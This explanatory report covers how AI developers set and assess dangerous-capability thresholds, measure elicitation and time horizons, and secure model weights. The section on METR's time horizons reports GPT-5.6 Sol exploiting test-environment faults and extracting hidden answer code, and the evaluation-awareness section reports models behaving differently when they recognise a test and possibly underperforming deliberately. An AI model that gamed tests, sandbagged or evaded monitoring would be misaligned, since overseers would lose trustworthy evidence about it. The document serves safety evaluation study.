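Anterola and colleagues consider the simulated network the best public indicator of the many-step abilities that companies' cyber thresholds describe, but warn that it does not directly estimate success against real organisations. For example, every run starts with the same access to the network, which makes the models comparable but leaves out the work of finding a way in. A real attacker might have several ways in and need only one to work. If two independent methods each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

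Anthropic's policy sets no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's results could not trigger one, although Anterola and colleagues note that the company continues to evaluate cyber abilities. The company that introduced AI Safety Levels has therefore not committed to adding safeguards at any particular result in the field where dangerous abilities are easiest to observe. Good measurement helps a tier system only if the developer has decided in advance how it will respond to the results.

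In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at Critical, the highest level of cyber risk it defines. In September it classified Astra as its first Critical model for cyber.

OpenAI's position in August was much like Anthropic's in biology the year before, since neither company could show that a model was below a threshold. But OpenAI reached a definite conclusion within weeks, while Anthropic still described the picture as ambiguous after nine months. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's threshold describes a capability that testers can observe, so one convincing success can be enough to show that a model has reached it.

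The designation is still OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and the threshold uses imprecise words such as "many" and "hardened". The rating is more credible because a developer has a commercial reason not to give its product the highest danger rating. But a developer also has some reason to advertise how capable its product is, so the rating is not entirely against its interest.

### Five versions of the AI research threshold

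The first difficulty with automated AI research was defining what to measure. The worry is that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems, which will speed up development further, until safety work can't keep pace. Anthropic has had a threshold for this since October 2024 and has revised it repeatedly.

| Date | Version of the policy | What the threshold covered or what changed |
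|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the rate of "effective scaling" |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Fitting "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The doubling must be in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity |
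| July 2026 | 3.4 | Progress must actually speed up; AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere does not count |

The first difficulty came with the entry-level threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, the company had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. As in its ASL-3 decision, it took the extra measure before settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

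Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy described the research threshold in terms of the pace of progress. Readers soon pointed out that the new wording could refer to either researchers' productivity or progress itself. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, because research also depends on things such as the computers available for experiments. Version 3.1 specified that Anthropic meant the pace of progress itself.

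In the policy's example, a developer normally uses three times as much computation each year and makes its training methods three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Eighteenfold growth would fall well short, because these gains multiply from year to year.

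Version 3.4 dealt with the subtler question of what the faster pace should be compared with. Suppose AI capabilities have never improved by more than ten points a year on some index without much help from AI. Growth in computing then slows, so the index would now rise by only five points a year without AI tools, but it still rises by ten with them. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, yet progress is no faster than it used to be.

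Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because such a trend might continue at the same pace. Progress now has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant contributions from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. In the example, the index would have to rise by 20 points a year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

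The change makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration. But one of its two comparisons is with how fast a developer would progress without AI tools, which nobody can observe. According to the changelog, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and according to the policy, it might be worth adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

A model also meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is a more conventional capability, but it would be hard to test until most of the staff were already unnecessary.

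### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Outside reviewers questioned Anthropic's assessments even before its models' measured results came close to the thresholds. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the evidence adequately supported this conclusion.

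The August report rated this risk as low, but with less conviction, according to the ai.rud.is post, because the best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic already had this problem in biology, where models passed most of the quick tests. Staff therefore relied more on measures of the overall pace of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Zinner quotes the report's finding that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, though it thought AI had been important in sustaining it.

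METR had access to an unredacted version and estimated that the private figures implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

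A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that accurately. Whether such a figure crosses the threshold depends on choices such as which benchmarks to include and which months to use as the baseline.

Later estimates were no more decisive. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's reports, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The true figure could therefore be above or below two. In a broader study published alongside its review, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two.

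The result also depended on models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who had only the published scores therefore lacked some of the most important evidence.

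It was also hard to work out what had caused the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. But reported productivity rose twelvefold while the pace of progress roughly doubled, which shows why the April clarification mattered. Under the other reading of version 3.0, the staff's estimates would have put the company far past the threshold.

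Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Publishing the evidence would make the assessment easier to check, but it could also make the danger worse.

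Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' study and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The company agreed within days, though on different grounds. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had written in its prospectus on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had determined that it met the threshold. Zinner quotes its explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

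These statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. Relying on expectation is practical because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when the company built the models. A developer that waits for the scores will learn of an acceleration months after it began. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it has failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But it did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

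The determination also shows that the acceleration threshold depends on how fast the company is progressing, while the CB-1 and cyber thresholds depend on what a particular model can do. Anthropic can therefore meet the acceleration threshold even if no released model does.

This makes some of the consequences unclear. The policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information readers need to judge the overall risk. It defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the AI research threshold. In November the company declared that threshold met but said its newest released model had not met it.

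Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything either. The current policy replaces the 2023 promise to pause training with a commitment to delay in more limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. In other cases, Anthropic plans measures such as keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. According to the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

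On 30 November Anthropic did announce a delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training, and that no incident had prompted the decision. It is therefore unclear how much the threshold influenced the decision. Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks fit, so it could have done the same without a threshold.

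## Why can a dangerous AI capability be discovered late?

Developers can discover a dangerous capability late for several reasons. Testers may fail to draw out an ability the model already has, or the model may become more capable after testing ends. The test may have too few hard tasks, or its results may be ambiguous. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

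Researchers also disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. If they do, even frequent testing may give little warning.

### Weak elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. The games have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, but they show how much a score can depend on the setup. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (another word for scaffolds). The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

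The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the older parts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
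|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so comparing scores within a row is fairer. The second harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. A tester who had only the Standard harness and chose low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 98%, and repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% result, so a user could have done better than the tester without a bigger budget.

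ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because giving every company's model the same minimal interface makes comparisons fair. But safety thresholds depend on the most a model can do, and finding that is a different aim from comparing models fairly.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. It also discarded the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was explaining why its own model deserved a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its account.

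OpenAI investigated because the low score was puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A developer has less reason to investigate a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, since that is the result it wants. The same faulty setting could therefore go unnoticed for longer in a safety test than in a public contest.

The effect also occurs outside games. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its safety framework, in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. The company promises to test with the best available scaffolds and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", partly because scaffolds keep improving.

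### Improvement after testing

A developer can test a model well and still have an outdated result a few months later, because people can improve a model after its initial training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such improvements and put them into five groups: giving the model tools, writing better prompts, building scaffolds, generating several solutions and selecting the best, and creating better data for further training.

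These methods help with different tasks, so the reviewers converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A method has a compute-equivalent gain of five if it improves a score as much as training the model with five times the computation would. Most of the methods had a gain above five, and some above 20. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

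An enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would have used up most of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy, and one equivalent to a 20-fold increase would have gone far past it. The reviewers collected published results and ran no experiments, and the models they covered are now very old. Later developers may also have built many of these methods into their models before testing them. But the problem remains, because outsiders can keep inventing tools for a model after its release.

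More recent estimates concern test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used time horizons to measure its effect on cyber skills. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly two hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when limited to 50 million.

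Longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more.

A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million.

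Testing a model with 2.5 million tokens is weak elicitation if an attacker could already afford 50 million. But suppose 50 million tokens cost $500 at the time of the test and $50 a year later. Attackers who could not previously afford the longer attempts can now make them, although the model hasn't changed. AISI warns that falling prices will make larger token budgets more accessible.

Extra tokens do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, increased the budgets on five public benchmarks beyond the levels that testers typically use:

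| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

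The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it covers only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more informative, since a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

Feedback seems to explain some of the variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. AISI suggests that computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This would make late gains more likely in hacking than in laboratory biology, because a hacker can often see within seconds whether an attempt has worked, while someone growing a virus may wait days and may misread the result.

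### Tests that run out of range

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task AI models can handle. METR hires skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this as a logistic curve, which one can write as:

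*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a *k* of 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take people, so a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

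A horizon measured on software tasks is also a poor guide to horizons in other fields. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

To estimate *h*, testers need some tasks that the model usually fails. Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR uses a mix of easy and hard tasks to find the lower and upper limits of a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not set a useful upper limit. METR estimated *h* at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

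Even after METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and *k* was again 1, a model that solved 80% of them would have a horizon of 32 hours, and one that solved 90% would have a horizon of 72 hours. Solving about three more tasks would therefore more than double the horizon. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

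The problem became much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often cheated. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. It did so more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

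| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper bound of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the attempts, it had no data on several informative long tasks, so little constrained the curve at the upper end.

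None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's software skills, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. But finding a hole in the test environment is itself a relevant skill if the concern is hacking.

METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable way to judge a model when a test fails, but it would work badly for a model that departed from the trend.

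AISI's cyber suite has a similar limit. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens.

Testers can add harder tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Fifty 40-hour tasks, each attempted by three people, would take 6,000 hours. If time horizons double every four months, a suite whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon will only just cover the horizon eight months later.

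METR has nevertheless extended the range of its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress continued on tasks that software can check, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Open-ended tasks may be closer to real research, but someone has to grade the answers, so longer and more realistic tests can introduce a new source of disagreement.

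### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, the measured rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% as a model went through further training. The researchers looked for it in the model's written reasoning, which is an imperfect measure because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, or mention the possibility without acting on it. They also found evidence that awareness made models less likely to behave covertly, so a test could make a model look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

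Testers have encountered this problem with later models. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved overtly and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that the model is safer or that the test is less effective, and METR says that determining which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

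Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for tests of how a model tends to behave. It matters less when a model passes a capability test, since the model has the ability whether or not it recognised the test. When a model fails, the result is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since it could in principle have underperformed deliberately. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

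### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, models scored close to chance until they reached a particular size and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, a developer may see almost no warning beforehand.

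In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, that chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Researchers who give credit only for complete answers will see almost no success and then a sharp rise, even though scoring each digit would show steady improvement.

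This is a good reason to measure partial progress. If the model had ten attempts at the whole sum, a tester would probably see no successes even when it was getting 70% of the digits right. Scoring individual digits would have shown the improvement much earlier.

Sudden changes in capability can still be dangerous, because the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. If an attack has ten necessary steps, an attacker who completes only nine fails. The model's skill at each step may therefore improve gradually while the number of successful attacks rises very quickly. A developer can get earlier warning by testing the steps separately, if it knows what they are and can test each one.

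Later work has made forecasting more practical. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from weaker models. Forecasting still requires a suitable test and enough earlier results, which are hard to get for a danger that nobody has thought of. AISI also lists as an open question whether testers can predict performance at high token budgets from runs at lower ones.

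### Steady trends and particular skills

Overall measures of AI progress have risen fairly steadily, which is the best evidence against expecting constant surprises. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though perhaps faster since 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports Epoch's estimate that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

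The pace can still change. METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and it later found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. But even when progress speeds up this much, it is far more gradual than an ability that appears suddenly.

Even when average capability rises steadily, a developer cannot predict from it when a particular dangerous skill will arrive, partly because models differ in their strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 on Epoch's index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Someone who used the overall index to predict which model was better at programming would be wrong.

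The differences can be much larger within one kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. AISI has also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so average performance can rise smoothly while many of the underlying skills change unevenly.

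Cyber skills are a more worrying case. AISI had estimated that time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than this trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or marked the start of faster progress.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows which score on a general index corresponds to the dangerous skill. Suppose the index rises by exactly 14 points a year, and experts think a model will be able to design a new pathogen once it scores 14 to 42 points above today's best. The ability would then arrive in one to three years. Measuring the trend more precisely would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about which score marks the threshold.

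Benchmarks can also make a danger seem closer than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models are much less capable at messy real work than benchmark-based forecasts suggest, and that the gap is growing. Kelly Hong (2026) supports part of this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index.

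These findings are a reason not to treat every high score as evidence of danger. They are less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may need only one success rather than the reliable work an employer needs.

### Learning late about a pathogen

Biologists also learn important facts late, such as the infectious dose of SARS-CoV-2, but a late measurement usually reveals a property that the virus sample had all along. Weak elicitation of an AI model likewise misses an ability that the model already has. But when a model improves after testing, it may have had no practical ability to do the task until someone built the right tool.

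A missed danger is also more likely to be noticed later in a pathogen than in an AI model. If a virus is more infectious than biologists thought, people fall ill, and doctors can investigate even if nobody was looking for that property. An AI model can have a dangerous ability for months without producing any such evidence, because nobody has prompted it in the right way. The first person to find the ability may also have a good reason to keep quiet about it.

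When a pathogen mutates, as SARS-CoV-2 did, a laboratory can sequence the variant and find the changes in its genome, which are a reason to test it again. An AI model can gain an ability from a new tool or a larger token budget while its weights stay the same, so a developer who checked only the weights would find no sign that the old test results were out of date.

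## What takes the place of transmission and containment when the hazard is software?

Biologists contain microbes because those that escape the laboratory can spread from person to person. An AI model doesn't spread that way, but it can do harm outside the developer's organisation if customers misuse it, someone steals its weights, the developer publishes them, or the model itself acts on outside systems. Each route has a rough counterpart in biology and needs its own safeguard.

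| Route | Nearest biological counterpart | Main safeguard | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through a hosted service, where customers use a model on the developer's computers | A laboratory that does work for outside customers | Filters, customer checks and bans | The product is information, and staff cannot read every request |
| Theft of the weights | Someone takes a vial from the freezer | Computer and physical security | The thief takes a copy, so nothing is missing afterwards |
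| Open release of the weights | Scientists publish a pathogen's genome | The decision not to release | A genome is only a starting point for making the organism, while weights run on any suitable computer |
| Actions by the model itself | A laboratory-acquired infection or an escape | Isolation, monitoring and training the model to keep to its task | A microbe does not look for weaknesses in the door |

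### Containing something that people want to use

Laboratories contain pathogens in order to study them, and a BSL-4 laboratory succeeds if no live pathogen ever escapes. A developer usually trains a model for other people to use. Blocking all access from outside the company would contain the model very well, but the company couldn't sell it.

AI safeguards therefore have to be selective. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which ten are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones will stop nearly all ten, along with about 50,000 harmless ones. A safety cabinet doesn't need to be selective, because holding back harmless microbes along with dangerous ones causes no problems.

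Selectivity also has advantages. A filter can block questions about growing viruses without affecting a student's history essay, and a vetted vaccine researcher can use a less restricted version of the model at the same time. Physical containment cannot be adjusted for each person in this way. However, unlike a sealed cabinet, a filter covers only the dangers its designers thought of.

Because copies of a model are identical, a developer that hosts all of them can block a newly discovered jailbreak for every customer at once, which nobody can do with a virus that is already circulating. But a copy outside the developer's control stays as capable as the original. It can still work after ten years on a disk, whereas an outbreak may die out as people become immune.

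### The ASL-3 deployment standard

Anthropic divided ASL-3 into a deployment standard, which deals with misuse, and a security standard, which deals with theft. It set out both in version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced, and activated them in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. To meet the deployment standard, the company had to do seven things:

1. Map the ways in which an attacker could use the system to cause a catastrophe.
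2. Build several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses.
3. Show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously useful help consistently.
4. Find and fix jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to the danger.
5. Decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and check it regularly.
6. Set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and put other controls in their place.
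7. Document how the model will meet the same criteria when a partner company hosts it.

The value of the layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through and the second and third layers add nothing. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because the same trick can defeat every layer.

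The word "consistently" makes the standard more lenient than biological containment, where a single infected technician can start an outbreak. The leniency is justified because someone trying to build a weapon will probably need many correct answers over weeks or months, so one leaked answer may be of little use.

Anthropic did not set a required number of hours of red-teaming or a pass mark, arguing that the right pass mark depended on other things, such as how quickly staff could respond to a jailbreak. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has met the standard.

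### Theft and RAND's five security levels

The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. It covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected meeting the standard to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

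Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of its security standard because further testing was supposed to confirm that the model would not help them much. The standard therefore depended on the same uncertain capability tests as the threshold. If the tests missed an ability useful to a state's weapons programme, the standard would have left out attackers whom the model could help substantially.

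Anthropic's exemption for "sophisticated" insiders covered anyone who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. A laboratory with the same rule would have to guard its freezer against outsiders and most of its staff, but not against anyone with a key. (The standard did still call for the company to limit and monitor access to the weights.)

The best-known scale for this kind of security is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposes five security levels (SL). Like the biosafety levels, they are cumulative.

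| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard security products, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
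| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND defines its security levels by the attacker they should stop, whereas biosafety levels depend on the microbe and the work being done with it. A company can therefore work towards SL3 without knowing exactly how dangerous its model is, though it still has to decide whether SL3 is enough. SL3 is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 because it also covers disgruntled employees.

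Weights are easier to contain than a pocket-sized vial in one respect, their size. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, while the text it writes takes up very little space. Suppose the weights are two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte leave the system each second. That is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second, but stealing the weights through the same connection would take about 23 days.

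But a thief who succeeds in stealing a model's weights needs much less skill than one who steals a pathogen and has to keep it alive and grow it. Besides the weights, RAND lists only two requirements, computers to run the model and knowledge of its basic design. The thief may be able to work out the design from the weights. RAND also counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

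Laboratories already operate at BSL-4, the top biosafety level, but in 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5, the top of its own scale, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND also defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attacks in question. The difference in purpose is again part of the problem. At SL5, the weights would stay on a completely isolated network except when customers were using the model, and RAND said that serving customers at this level would need further research.

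RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed proposals, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

Later work suggests that SL5 is still a goal. In February 2026, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement as an example of how hard the higher tiers would be for one company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to develop a standard for reaching SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) presents a first revision of one. In *Security*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. This is a personal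 estimate, as companies do not publish their levels.

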